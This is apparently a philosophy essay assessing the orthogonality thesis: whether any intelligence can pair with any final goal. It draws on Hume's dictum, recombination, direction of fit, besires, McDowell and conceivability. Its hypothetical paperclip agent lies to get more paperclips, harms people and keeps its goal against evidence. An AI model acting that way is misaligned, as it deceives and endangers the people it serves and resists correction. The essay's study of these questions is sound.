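Some properties seem to exclude each other. Nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, or weigh exactly one kilogram and exactly two. Lewis describes three ways David Armstrong could explain such cases. First, some of the supposed properties might not be real. "Not red", for instance, applies to bananas, snow and the sea, which have nothing in particular in common. Second, some might be real but overlap. Having a mass of two kilograms might consist in having two separate one-kilogram parts, and colours may be complicated surface structures. Third, the exclusion might be only a law of nature. If positive and negative charge are simple properties, a particle could in principle have both, though the actual laws forbid it.

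Each of these explanations has problems. Lewis asks why an object made of two one-kilogram parts can't also have the property of weighing one kilogram, since a whole often shares properties with its parts. He also points out that David Armstrong's account of laws derives every law of exclusion from a further exclusion that is strictly necessary, though the theory was meant to avoid strictly necessary exclusions.

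*Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (Caulton 2024) gives a simpler reply, which is to treat colour as a variable that takes one value for each object, like a dial that points to one number at a time. Red excludes green for the same reason that the dial can't point to both 3 and 7. The setting of one dial should not restrict the setting of another. If objects a and b can each be red or green and each be round or square, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of settings for each object and 4 × 4 = 16 for both, and in none of them is anything both red and green. This keeps most of what was attractive in recombination, but we have to know which properties are settings of the same dial before we can count possibilities.

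There could be other exclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Combinatorialism* asks why some simple properties shouldn't just be incompatible, without further explanation. Relations raise the same problem. If "earlier than" were a simple relation, unrestricted recombination would require a world in which a is earlier than b and b is earlier than a. David Armstrong concedes that whether simple things combine freely is an empirical question. He thinks we should accept that they do unless evidence refutes it, because this makes the theory of possibility so simple. That is a much weaker case than a proof. The theory is also hard to state rigorously. Sider (2005), in *Another Look at Armstrong's Combinatorialism*, finds the idea of rearrangement attractive but says that his own best attempts at a rigorous version have counterexamples.

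### Could the Queen have had other parents?

Saul Kripke thought that the Queen could not have come from any sperm and egg other than the ones she actually came from. If he was right, there is a necessary connection between her and two things wholly distinct from her. Followers of Hume reply that however closely we examine the Queen, we find only that she did come from those cells, just as she did sit on a certain throne, and we never find a feature that ties her to them by necessity.

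deRosset tries to turn this reasoning against them. He considers a table called Abel, made from a piece of Tennessee wood called Elvis. Could it have been made from Crowe, a piece of wood from Australia? Suppose so. Work on a piece of wood in Australia need not disturb a workshop in Tennessee, so it should be possible to make Abel from Elvis and, in the same world, make from Crowe whatever table could have come from it. One of those tables was supposed to be Abel. Then there is a world in which Abel is made entirely from Elvis and also entirely from Crowe, which is absurd. So Abel could not have been made from Crowe.

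A Humean can deny that the two processes are always independent. Perhaps making Abel in Australia by itself prevents anyone from making Abel in Tennessee. deRosset replies that this would be a strange kind of prevention, because nothing in the Tennessee workshop would have to be different. Someone who examined the wood, the tools and the workers there would find no feature that stopped Abel from being made. If failing to find such a feature is a good reason to reject necessary connections, it should be an equally good reason to reject this kind of prevention.

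The argument largely fails against Lewis's version of recombination, which concerns duplicates rather than the original objects. A world can contain an exact duplicate of Abel made of Australian wood, whether or not we would call it Abel. For the same reason, the argument does little to undermine free recombination of beliefs and goals. Kripke's reasoning might suggest that a particular agent, made in a particular way, could not have had a different origin, but free recombination requires only that *some* agent could have the beliefs and the goal together.

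### Properties that are powers

A deeper disagreement is about properties themselves. Some philosophers think that having negative charge just is having the power to repel other negative charges, along with a few similar powers. If they are right, electrons could not exist without the tendency to repel each other, because that tendency is part of what makes them electrons. Two electrons side by side would have to move apart unless something counteracted the repulsion.

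Humeans say that charge might have obeyed different laws. They can describe a world in which particles with the same property attract each other, but their opponents will answer that this property isn't negative charge. Hildebrand surveys several theories that place necessity in properties, kinds or laws to try to explain why nature is so regular. Humeans think the regularity is just a fact about how things happen to be arranged.

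Wilson observes that the two sides find it hard to criticise each other without assuming the point about the dictum that they dispute. She tries to avoid this by starting from what most Humeans accept, for example that certain kinds of things must have certain intrinsic properties. She argues that the facts that justify believing in such necessities also justify believing in some causal necessities. In her view, Humeans can resist this argument only by saying something implausible or making special exceptions.

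### The dictum as a working rule

Some defenders recommend using the dictum without trying to prove it. In *Structural Parsimony*, Guigon turns it into advice not to "necessarily connect distinct entities beyond necessity". This advice, like the advice not to assume more things than you need, can be sensible even if there are some necessary connections. But it can't establish that a particular combination is possible. Following it only means preferring a theory that allows the combination to one that doesn't, if both explain everything else equally well.

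Caulton's defence is also practical, and comes from physics. If we let the things that exist according to a physical theory vary independently, we get a wider range of possibilities than the theory's laws allow. He argues that we need this wider range. If a theory's laws are deterministic, no two histories that obey them can have the same past and different futures. But this is poor evidence that the future is nothing over and above the past, and we see that it is something more by considering histories that break the laws.

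We can also use the dictum in the other direction, to infer what exists from what is possible. If some combinations of supposedly basic items are impossible, that is a sign that we have started from the wrong items. Suppose a theory treats the distances between objects as the basic facts about space. If a is three metres from b and b is four metres from c, then a can't be ten metres from c, so the theory needs an extra rule forbidding such combinations. Caulton cites the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who regards this as a reason to take paths through space as basic instead, which removes the need for the rule. Caulton adds that we can apply the dictum this way to physical theories in the mathematical form physicists use, without first translating them into formal logic.

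But no counterexample can refute the dictum when it is used this way. If beliefs and goals turned out not to combine freely, someone following Caulton's method would conclude that they were not the basic, independent items of psychology, and would look for others. Caulton makes no claim about minds, and the possibilities he describes are relative to a list of what exists, so we can't use them to decide whether beliefs and goals belong on that list as separate entries.

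### What minds would have to be like

Lewis's principle yields the paperclip agent only if the agent's beliefs and its goal are wholly distinct. They can't share parts, as they might if a single pattern of activity in its brain were both its understanding of pain and its wish to prevent pain. We can't always tell from the names of two things whether they share parts. Lewis points out that if *hydrogen atom* and *helium atom* were simple properties, David Armstrong's theory would imply that a single atom could have been both. But the two kinds of atom share some ingredients, so the principle doesn't apply to them, and nobody could have learned that from the words "hydrogen" and "helium".

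The states would also have to be classified as particular beliefs and desires by their intrinsic nature alone. Recombination gives us duplicates of states, and a duplicate need not belong to every kind the original does. A forger's perfect copy of a ten-pound note is not a ten-pound note, because being one depends on who issued it. If being a belief about physics depends on what caused the state, or on what else its owner thinks and wants, then a duplicate of the state in another person might not be a belief about physics. This question is more pressing for desires, since people usually define a desire by what it disposes its owner to do.

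Even then, the two states would have to belong to one agent. Lewis's principle allows a duplicate of a physicist's belief to exist next to a duplicate of a desire for paperclips, even inside the same skull if there is room. It doesn't follow that one agent knows physics and wants paperclips. For that, an agent has to use the belief in pursuing the goal, which depends on how the two states are connected to each other and to the rest of the mind.

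## Whether belief and desire are distinct in the required sense

Humeans usually explain why beliefs and desires are different with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But if the man's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

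Beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires give us a reason to make the world fit them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith (1988) uses it to argue that no belief can be a motive, because to have a motive is to have a goal, and people try to make the world fit their goals, not their beliefs.

Smith allows that a belief can give a rational person a new desire, and denies only that the belief would be her motive for acquiring it. So even if direction of fit shows that beliefs and desires are different, some beliefs might always bring certain desires with them. Similarly, being convex on one side and being concave on the other are different properties of a curved line, but no line could have one without the other.

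### Can we define direction of fit?

The "should" in this account needs explaining, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) Smith replaces it with a claim about how the two states tend to behave. If someone seems to perceive that p is false, her belief that p will tend to disappear, but her desire that p will tend to persist and to dispose her to bring p about. When Nora looks into the empty cupboard, she will tend to stop believing that there is tea in it but go on wanting tea.

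Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give several counterexamples to Smith's test. On a hot day, an experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle ahead, but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would make him doubt it. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but her desire disappears whenever they start losing. By Smith's test, Jim does not believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and Sue's desire looks more like a belief.

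If we tried to deal with the driver by counting only perceptions that she accepts as accurate, the definition of belief would be circular, because to accept that her eyes are showing her a wet road is to believe that the road is wet. Sobel and Copp think that every version of the test either uses mere appearances and gives the wrong results, or uses beliefs and is circular.

Another option is to keep the "should" and say that different standards apply to beliefs and desires. Sobel and Copp reply that the states must already differ in some other way, which explains why different standards apply to them. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, argues that a difference in standards would not help the Humean, because two standards can apply to one state at once. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage to believe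 it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it, but these don't contradict each other because they are different sorts of reason. In the same way, a single state might be open to criticism both as a belief and as a desire.

None of this shows that beliefs and desires are the same. Sobel and Copp think the two probably differ in what they do, but in many ways at once, including the part they play in reasoning.

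### Believing without being moved

Smith's other argument bears more directly on whether the two can exist apart:

1. If judging an act to be right were a single state, both a belief and a motivation, nobody could have the belief without the motivation.
2. But someone who is depressed or listless can judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it.
3. So the belief and the motivation are distinct, and the motivation, when there is any, comes from a separate desire.

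According to the second premise, somebody could hold any supposedly motivating belief and be unmoved by it. Smith relies on Michael Stocker's observation that a person in despair or exhaustion often "sees all the good to be won or saved" and still lacks the will to pursue it. Alfred Mele gives the example of Eve, who has unexpectedly lost her husband and children. She still believes she has a duty to care for her sick uncle, but she has no motivation to do it.

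Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, points out that the conclusion follows only with the further principle that if someone can be in a state without being motivated, that state is never the ultimate source of motivation. But it seems that people can also have desires without being motivated. Russell Goddard was so anxious to be well enough for his son's wedding that he underwent electroshock therapy, though he had always hated the idea. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. It is natural to say that he badly wanted to go but had no motivation to. If the principle is correct, his desire could not have been the ultimate source of motivation even on a good day, and the Humean theory is false.

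A Humean could answer that Goddard was slightly motivated without noticing it. Or perhaps he was convinced that he would fail, in which case Mele would say that he wished to go but did not desire to. But people who think that moral beliefs motivate can give either answer about Eve.

Goddard's case also makes it harder to use depression to support claim 2, that no single belief entails a desire. If he could want to go to the wedding without being moved, Eve could want to look after her uncle without being moved, and her inertia would not show that she has the belief but lacks the desire. A better example would be someone in good spirits who believes that he has a duty and doesn't care. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist and disagree about whether he has the belief or only uses the words.

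Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, raises the same doubt about people with depression. She cites studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and viewed themselves and their future too negatively. They may therefore no longer fully believe or understand what they say about their duties. The studies don't settle this, since Eve could be far too gloomy about her prospects and still be clear about what she owes her uncle.

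### Besires

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a supposed single state that is both a belief and a desire. Smith calls the idea incoherent because a besire that p would have to tend both to disappear and to persist when its holder perceived that not p. Bromwich replies that the two tendencies can concern different things. If I believe that adultery is wrong, I will give up the belief if I find a decisive reason to think it false. Meanwhile, the belief may dispose me to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. According to Law, Little (1997) argues similarly in *Virtue as knowledge* that one state can have two contents, each with its own direction of fit. These replies answer the charge of incoherence but don't show that there are any besires.

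If the belief that adultery is wrong were a besire, claim 2 would be false, because anyone with that belief would already want to be faithful. Claim 3, that no complete set of beliefs entails a desire, would also be false. Claim 1, that action needs a desire, could still be true, since a besire is a desire. Claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, could also still be true, because an agent could be extremely intelligent without believing that adultery is wrong.

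*A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as a real example and describes a novelist who hopes to win the Nobel Prize, though his self-published book has sold twenty copies. Like a desire, his hope can survive strong evidence that he won't win, but like a belief, it tends to vanish once the committee has announced another winner. Hope also isn't simply a belief plus a desire. For example, Vera and Alex each get a lottery ticket. Both believe that they could win but probably won't, and both would like to. Yet Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy, while Vera won't let herself hope.

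Even if hope is a besire, it does not threaten any of the claims on the list. Alex's belief that he might win does not bring a desire with it, and neither does Vera's. Besires block claim 2 only if some ordinary-looking belief is a besire, so that nobody could have the belief without the desire.

### Seeing what a kind person sees

John McDowell thinks the Humean misdescribes what a virtuous person knows. In *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979), he gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. A Humean would explain this by her belief that the friend needs comforting and her concern for her friends. McDowell grants, for the sake of argument, that this belief alone cannot move her. But she was also aware of other facts, such as how enjoyable the party would be, and among them all she saw the friend's trouble as the one that mattered.

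According to McDowell, virtuous people don't reach this view by weighing reasons. When courage requires a soldier to stay at his post, a courageous soldier still values his life but doesn't see the danger as a reason to leave. McDowell says the reason for staying has "silenced" the others. A soldier who stays only after a struggle with himself does the right thing, but he isn't virtuous in this sense and doesn't fully share the courageous soldier's view. A soldier who runs away doesn't share it either, because his desire to escape has clouded his appreciation of what he sees.

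So McDowell would reject the second premise of Smith's argument, at least for the virtuous person's view of a situation. Eve may know that her uncle is ill and that she has a duty to him, but if she is unmoved, she doesn't see the situation exactly as a kind person would.

A Humean will want to divide the kind person's view into a belief that doesn't motivate and a desire that does. McDowell asks which desire this could be. Concern for her friends is not enough, because it could also lead her to comfort a friend when she thought she ought to be somewhere else. McDowell thinks a general desire to live as one should doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can reduce living well to a set of rules, however subtle. To understand what such a desire aims at, we have to learn to see particular situations as the virtuous person sees them, so we can't use the desire to explain what that way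 of seeing consists in.

This argument concerns what we can understand separately, which isn't the same as what can exist separately. People may be unable to describe the taste of coffee without mentioning coffee, but a chemist might still produce the taste without using any. Smith finds it incredible that a virtuous person could not keep her moral knowledge if she lost her motivation. He thinks she is reliably motivated because being virtuous partly consists in having certain desires. *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu 2016) also ties virtue closely to desire.

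There is also a danger that no example could count against McDowell. If every failure to act shows that the person's view was clouded, we need another way to tell when a view is clouded. Here McDowell means only to show that weakness of will does not quickly refute the thesis that virtue is knowledge.

If McDowell is right, claim 3 is false. A complete set of beliefs that included the kind person's view of her friend's trouble would motivate its holder to help, so nobody with those beliefs could care only about paperclips. Claim 2 would also be false if seeing a fact as decisive counts as a single belief. But his argument does not undermine claim 4 unless great intelligence requires seeing things as a kind person does. A confidence trickster can predict a kind woman's behaviour well enough to rob her, and McDowell's argument does not show that a much cleverer agent would need to share her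 view.

### Answering a question

Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs can motivate, not only moral ones. In Bromwich's example, Carole asks David whether the knives and forks are on the table. He believes they are, he hears the question, and he has no wish to mislead or ignore her, so he says yes. To explain his answer, a Humean has to add that he wants to be honest or helpful. Bromwich thinks the belief is enough to dispose him to answer, although a contrary desire, such as a wish to give Carole the silent treatment, could stop him.

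If Bromwich is wrong, David could believe that the cutlery is on the table, hear the question, and stay silent just because he had no relevant desire. She finds that explanation odd, since we would expect him to have some motive for not answering. A Humean might reply that everybody has a standing desire to cooperate in conversation. But a three-year-old will tell you when asked that there is jam on her hands, and Bromwich doubts that the child has such a sophisticated desire. The child could still have a simpler one, such as wanting to please whoever asked.

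Bromwich also appeals to an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959). They had people do dull, repetitive tasks and paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got one dollar came to rate the tasks more highly, whereas those who got twenty still found them dull. Bromwich infers that when people act against a belief without a good reason, they tend to lose the belief, which is what we should expect if having a belief involves being disposed to act on it. But Festinger compared the urge to remove such an inconsistency to hunger and thirst. A Humean can accept that comparison and say that the participants wanted to be consistent.

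If Bromwich is right, claim 1 is false, because David acted without a desire. The other claims are hardly affected. The paperclip agent might be disposed to answer questions about physics truthfully, but it would still lie whenever lying would get it more paperclips. Only moral beliefs could make claim 2 false. If the belief that it is right to be faithful disposes everyone who holds it to be faithful, the belief brings a desire with it, since a desire is any state that disposes its holder to bring something about. David's answer about the cutlery doesn't show that moral beliefs have this effect.

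### Defining each state by the other

Even if all these objections fail, and beliefs and desires are different states that we never find fused, Hume's dictum that there are no necessary connections between distinct things may not apply to them. The dictum covers only things that we classify by what they are like in themselves. Bromwich quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire partly in terms of each other. For Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to do what would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do what would help get one what one wants if that belief and all one's others were true.

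A copy of a desire, like the forged banknote, might therefore not be the same kind of thing as the original. If Janet's desire for a mango is the state that makes her go wherever she thinks there are mangoes, a copy of that state in a different brain might make its owner go somewhere unrelated to mangoes, or nowhere at all. The dictum may guarantee that the copy could exist, but not that it would be a desire for a mango.

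This doesn't show that beliefs and desires *can't* combine freely, and Stalnaker's definition fits the idea that they can. He writes that a desire disposes someone to act in a certain way given her beliefs, "whatever they are", so he evidently expects the same desire to work with many different beliefs. But describing how a desire would work with any beliefs doesn't prove that every combination of the two is possible.

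The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numbers called rewards and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It helps express a goal only because the rewards, once combined, rank some ways of behaving above others. A program that minimized its total from the same rewards would have the opposite goal. So even if engineers store the rewards in a separate file from everything the program knows about the world, that file is not a goal apart from how the program uses it.

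### Copying brain states

A Humean could fall back on a claim about the physical states that play the roles of belief and desire. Suppose that a physicist's knowledge consists in a pattern of connections in her brain, and that a collector's love of paperclips consists in a pattern in his. We can describe both patterns by their shape and chemistry, without mentioning what they do. If the patterns share no parts, Lewis's recombination principle implies that exact copies of both could exist in the same skull.

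But the copies would belong to one agent only if the agent used its beliefs about physics in pursuing its love of paperclips. For example, if it learns that a certain steel snaps when bent, it should stop ordering that steel.

Abel and Ho describe a test of this kind that psychologists use on animals. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. They conclude that the rat was pursuing a goal in the light of what it knew if it soon stops going to the old place, and that it was acting from habit if it keeps going there. Abel and Ho say that combining goals with knowledge in this flexible way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The test shows that some animals can keep a goal while their knowledge changes. But two copied patterns could fail by the same standard, if changing one made no difference to what the other did.

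Abel and Ho also explain why we can't make a new agent by mixing the behaviour of two old ones. Suppose one rat wants a big cheese and a small blue cheese, and takes a path that passes the blue one. Another wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and takes a different path. Averaging the two paths gives a rat that walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To get a rat that collects all three, we have to combine the goals first and then let the rat plan a new path. Likewise, combining the physicist's knowledge with the collector's goal would require something that could plan from both.

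Copying the connecting tissue too may not be enough. The physicist's connections join her knowledge to her own goals, the collector's join his goal to his own beliefs, and there may be no brain anywhere whose connections would join her knowledge to his goal. In that case we could apply Lewis's principle to smaller parts, such as single particles, which it allows us to arrange in any way. If *some* arrangement of particles would be an agent that knows all of physics and wants only paperclips, the principle implies that such an agent is possible. To find out whether any arrangement would be one, we need a theory of what makes something a belief or a goal, which the principle doesn't provide.

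Another problem is that what a belief is about may depend partly on its owner's environment. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every way that matters to their thinking, yet she would have been thinking about water and her double about XYZ. Many philosophers conclude from this case that environment does partly determine what a belief is about. If they are right, a copy of the physicist's brain state might not be a belief about steel.

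This problem is less serious if we copy the agent's surroundings as well. The agent's world can contain steel and paperclips, and the agent can have had whatever past dealings with them its thoughts require. The problem would remain only if the history needed for a certain belief ruled out a certain goal. McDowell discusses the idea that we can see some things as mattering only because other people have brought us to care about them. But people can stop caring, so an agent that once cared about others might not care about them now.

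### Nurses and torturers

For many single beliefs, we don't need to copy anything. A nurse and a torturer can both believe that a needle will hurt, though only the nurse wants to spare the patient pain. The belief therefore doesn't entail the desire, whatever beliefs and desires turn out to be. Such pairs are common and are good evidence for claim 2, except for moral beliefs, where opponents can say that the unmoved person doesn't really have the belief.

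But the nurse and the torturer also disagree about many other things, such as whether the patient deserves to suffer. Perhaps these beliefs, taken together, explain why they want different things. As with Anna and the party, we can't rule this out by checking beliefs one at a time. An actual counterexample would have to be two people who agree about everything but have different final goals, and nobody has ever found such a pair.

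## Conceivability and the space of possible minds

Where we can't find an actual example, we can try to imagine one. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of his machine that wants only to count grains of sand. He mainly wants to stop readers assuming that a machine would have something like human motives, and he doesn't offer the remark as a proof. But it is tempting to treat it as one:

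1. We can conceive of an extremely intelligent agent whose only final goal is to count grains of sand.
2. Whatever we can conceive of is possible.
3. So such an agent is possible.
4. So that level of intelligence does not exclude that goal.

The step from 3 to 4 is sound, because one possible example is enough. For another goal, such as calculating the digits of pi forever, we would have to run the argument again. Line 1 needs the words "extremely intelligent" because a camera and a simple program could count grains of sand, and picturing them doesn't show whether a brilliant agent could care only about counting sand. Line 2 is Hume's principle about conceiving, and whether it is true depends on what we mean by "conceive".

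### Seeing no contradiction

For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. They saw no contradiction in the idea, so in one sense they could conceive of such a method. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that it is impossible.

Philosophers call this sense of the word, in which we can't rule something out, negative conceivability. Something is positively conceivable if we can imagine a situation in which it is true. They also distinguish what is conceivable at first sight, or "prima facie", from what is ideally conceivable, which would still be conceivable however well anybody reasoned about it. A method for trisecting every angle with compass and straightedge was negatively conceivable at first sight, but never ideally conceivable.

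If a claim were possible whenever we saw no contradiction in it, an opponent of orthogonality could use that principle too. Let P be the claim that an extremely intelligent agent wants only paperclips. A defender sees no contradiction in P and concludes that P is possible (◇P). Her opponent sees no contradiction in the idea that some necessary truth rules P out, and concludes that P is possibly necessarily false (◇□¬P). In the standard logic for this kind of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so P is impossible (□¬P), which contradicts the defender's conclusion. The defender can fairly reply that she can imagine a situation with the agent in it, whereas her opponent has only failed to see anything wrong with a general statement. But then she has to rely on positive conceivability.

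Line 2 is much more plausible if it is about ideal conceivability, but then line 1 is harder to establish. Suppose someone thinks that anyone who fully understood other people's pain would have to care about it. He expects that enough careful thought about an agent that knows everything and wants only paperclips would reveal a conflict in the description. If we call the agent ideally conceivable, we are saying that he is wrong, and we can't establish that by imagining the agent for a few minutes.

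### Picturing the factory

When we try to imagine the paperclip agent, most of us probably picture a machine that designs reactors, answers physics questions correctly and fills warehouses with paperclips. We can also picture a man with a ruler and compass who draws some arcs across an angle, measures the result and finds three equal parts. This doesn't show that he has a method for every angle, because we haven't imagined which arcs he draws. If we tried to specify them, we would find that no such method exists.

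Whether the picture of the factory leaves out anything important depends on which claim we want to support. Free recombination covers every belief, including whatever a kind person believes when she sees that a friend is in trouble. McDowell could accept everything in the picture and still deny that the machine sees the friend's trouble as she does. The picture is better evidence for claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, and a desire is a disposition to bring something about. If we imagine a machine that would, in almost any circumstances, find a way to make more paperclips, we have imagined something intelligent that wants paperclips. But we have imagined only that its plans succeed, without knowing how it arrives at them.

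Peter van Inwagen is sceptical that imagination can settle remote questions of this kind. To know whether there could be transparent iron, for example, we would need to imagine how its atoms could let light through, not just picture a clear block labelled "iron". Hardly anyone who claims to imagine transparent iron has imagined it in that detail.

We don't need to imagine every detail, though. I can imagine a crowd in a square without imagining exactly 4,316 people. *Modal epistemology made concrete* explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. We can imagine the crowd *as determinate*, meaning that we take it to have some exact size, without imagining it *determinately*, which would require settling on that size. The paper proposes that we decide which details we can leave open mainly by analogy with cases we know. We know that crowds come in all sizes, so we can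 leave the number of people open.

For the paperclip agent, the missing detail is how so much understanding fits together with so narrow a goal. A brilliant engineer who spends his life on a pointless hobby is decent evidence that considerable skill can serve an odd goal, but such human analogies become weaker as we imagine agents that know far more than any engineer. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, points out that a human mind has only finitely many possible states, and argues that some minds have so many more that no human could fully understand them. If so, nobody can imagine a vastly superhuman agent in full detail. But this is just as true of an agent that wants to relieve suffering, so it gives us no special reason to doubt that such an agent could want paperclips.

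### Water that isn't H₂O

Careful reasoning may not reveal every impossibility. Water is H₂O, and Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) that it could not have been anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Illusions* treats the idea that water could have been something else as a leading example of an impossibility that strikes some people as possible. Thinking alone can't correct the mistake, because it took chemistry to find out what water is. Putnam, in a passage that Salmon quotes, says that we can imagine experiences that would convince us that water isn't H₂O, but that "conceivability is no proof of possibility".

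People who seem to imagine water without hydrogen are usually imagining something possible, such as Twin Earth with its lakes of XYZ, and describing it wrongly. We might be making the same mistake about the paperclip agent. If nobody can understand pain without a nervous system that also makes them want to prevent it, then we have imagined a machine that perfectly predicts what people in pain will do and say but doesn't understand pain.

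This would be a serious problem for free recombination. It would matter less for claim 4, because "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense is more like "clock" than like "water". Anything that keeps time well enough is a clock, whatever it has inside, and anything that predicts and plans well enough is intelligent. It also wouldn't make people near the factory much safer. A machine that doesn't really understand pain could still melt down an ambulance, just as a liquid that only looks and behaves like water can still drown people.

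Yablo concludes from such cases that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, but that later knowledge can overturn this evidence. On his account, someone who says that we have conceived of an impossibility should be able to name a fact that makes it impossible, and to show that we made the mistake because we didn't know that fact or what follows from it. This is easy for gold with 78 protons, because the fact is gold's atomic number, which people once didn't know. Those who think the paperclip agent is impossible have suggested several candidates, such as a moral truth that moves everyone who believes it, but none is nearly as well established as gold's atomic number. Until one is, our ability to imagine the agent is some evidence that it is possible.

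### How many minds there are

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that something is impossible because they can't imagine it. In an example Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found such a woman attractive and never asked whether an insect would. Someone who asks why a machine would bother making paperclips, when making them is no fun, may be making a similar mistake.

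Bostrom suggests thinking of all possible minds as points in a space, with human beings in one small cluster. If we saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, we might not be able to tell which was whose, even though the two people seem very different to us.

The idea of such a space goes back at least to Aaron Sloman's *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). According to Yampolskiy, Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without, and instead to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by how the minds are designed. Yudkowsky later described a map with a tiny circle for all humans inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, with the rest of the map for minds in general.

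He also argues from the size of the space of possible minds. Suppose that designing a mind takes a million yes-or-no choices, so that there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs. Then, according to Arbital, the claim that at least one mind has a certain property gets 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and the claim that none has it gets just as many chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes a billion choices instead and concludes, more cautiously, that if most minds would have some property we dislike, we can "maybe" find a special design that lacks it.

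The word "chances" suggests a lottery. If N designs each had an independent probability p of wanting only paperclips, the probability that at least one of them did would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million choices, N is about 10^301,030. Even if p were as small as 10^−300,000, we should expect around 10^1,030 designs that want only paperclips. But if p is zero, the expected number is zero, however large N is. Someone who thinks that great intelligence rules out such a goal thinks that p is zero for highly intelligent designs, so counting designs gives them no reason to change their mind. The designs are also not independent of one another. If something about understanding pain makes indifference to it impossible, then indifference is impossible in every design that understands pain.

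Ruling out a combination of traits hardly makes the space smaller. Suppose the first of the million choices is whether the mind understands pain, and the second is whether it is indifferent to pain in others. If no mind can have both traits, we have to cross out a quarter of the designs, but the number left still has 301,030 digits, as the original did. So a space of possible minds can be unimaginably large without containing a particular kind of mind.

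Even infinitely many minds need not be very varied. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many by taking a mind with a favourite number N, copying it with N + 1 as the favourite, and repeating this forever. All of these minds could want the same thing. He also treats each mind as a program, and so as a whole number, but notes that not every whole number encodes a mind. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide such questions for every program, so we can't simply go through the numbers and pick out the minds. We therefore can't learn how many minds there are, or what they want, by counting possible programs.

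Sloman expects the space of designs to have "many significant discontinuities", places where a small change to a design makes a large difference to how it works. If he is right, we can't assume that we could gradually adjust the goal of a mind we know until it wants only paperclips, without impairing its intelligence along the way.

### Minds that think 2 + 2 = 5

Arbital considers the objection that the argument from size proves too much, since among so many possible minds, some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Some may, but we would expect such a mind to be feeble, badly flawed in other ways, or hard to specify. Someone who finds a love of paperclips equally strange can say the same about minds that have it. Arbital concedes that for a reader who doesn't already accept orthogonality, the size of the space supports "at best" an ultraweak version of the thesis, which is apparently that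 some possible mind wants paperclips, however stupid or defective it may be. Claim 4 is much stronger, because it says that such a mind can have any level of intelligence.

In the discussion below the article, one critic compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Each has only one (for 12, it is 2 × 2 × 3). The critic also gives the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins and pins to paperclips. It might pay for each exchange and end up with what it had at the start. The size of the space supports the existence of powerful agents like this as much as it supports the existence of powerful paperclip-maximisers. Defenders of orthogonality usually reply that circular preferences don't count as goals. The critic answers that a better understanding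 of intelligence might then exclude other goals too, and that the thesis is empty if "goal" just means whatever a powerful agent can want.

A reply in the same discussion grants that anyone who treated the argument from size as complete would be "proving much too much", but defends the argument as a corrective for people who begin by asking what AIs want, as if AIs were a newly discovered tribe. That seems to me the right use for the argument, though claim 4 then needs support from other arguments.

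Arbital says that these other arguments don't work equally well for 2 + 2 = 5, but one version of Hume's argument does. In that version, every preference has some cause inside the agent, so an agent that worked differently could have a different preference. Beliefs about arithmetic have causes too, so the same reasoning applies to them. Arbital's better version is that there are no preferences among the quarks, so a designer can change how an agent ranks its options without affecting how it predicts what quarks will do. There are no numbers among the quarks either, but we use arithmetic to make predictions, so an agent that expects two crates of steel and two more to make five will keep running out of steel. Preferring paperclips to people need not make any of an agent's predictions wrong, provided that its preferences are separate from its predictions.

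Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips has as much reason to do good science as one that wants people to be happy, because both need to predict the results of their actions. Arbital finds no comparable reason to think that bad arithmetic would be harmless. Goals and beliefs also differ when an agent examines itself. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to look up, and will change its mind when it does. But an agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it keeps wanting them, because it would then expect to end up with fewer.

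Finally, there are designs for agents that work in the same way whatever goal we give them, but nobody has a design for an agent that plans well whatever we tell it the sum of 2 and 2 is.

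## Agent designs that accept any goal

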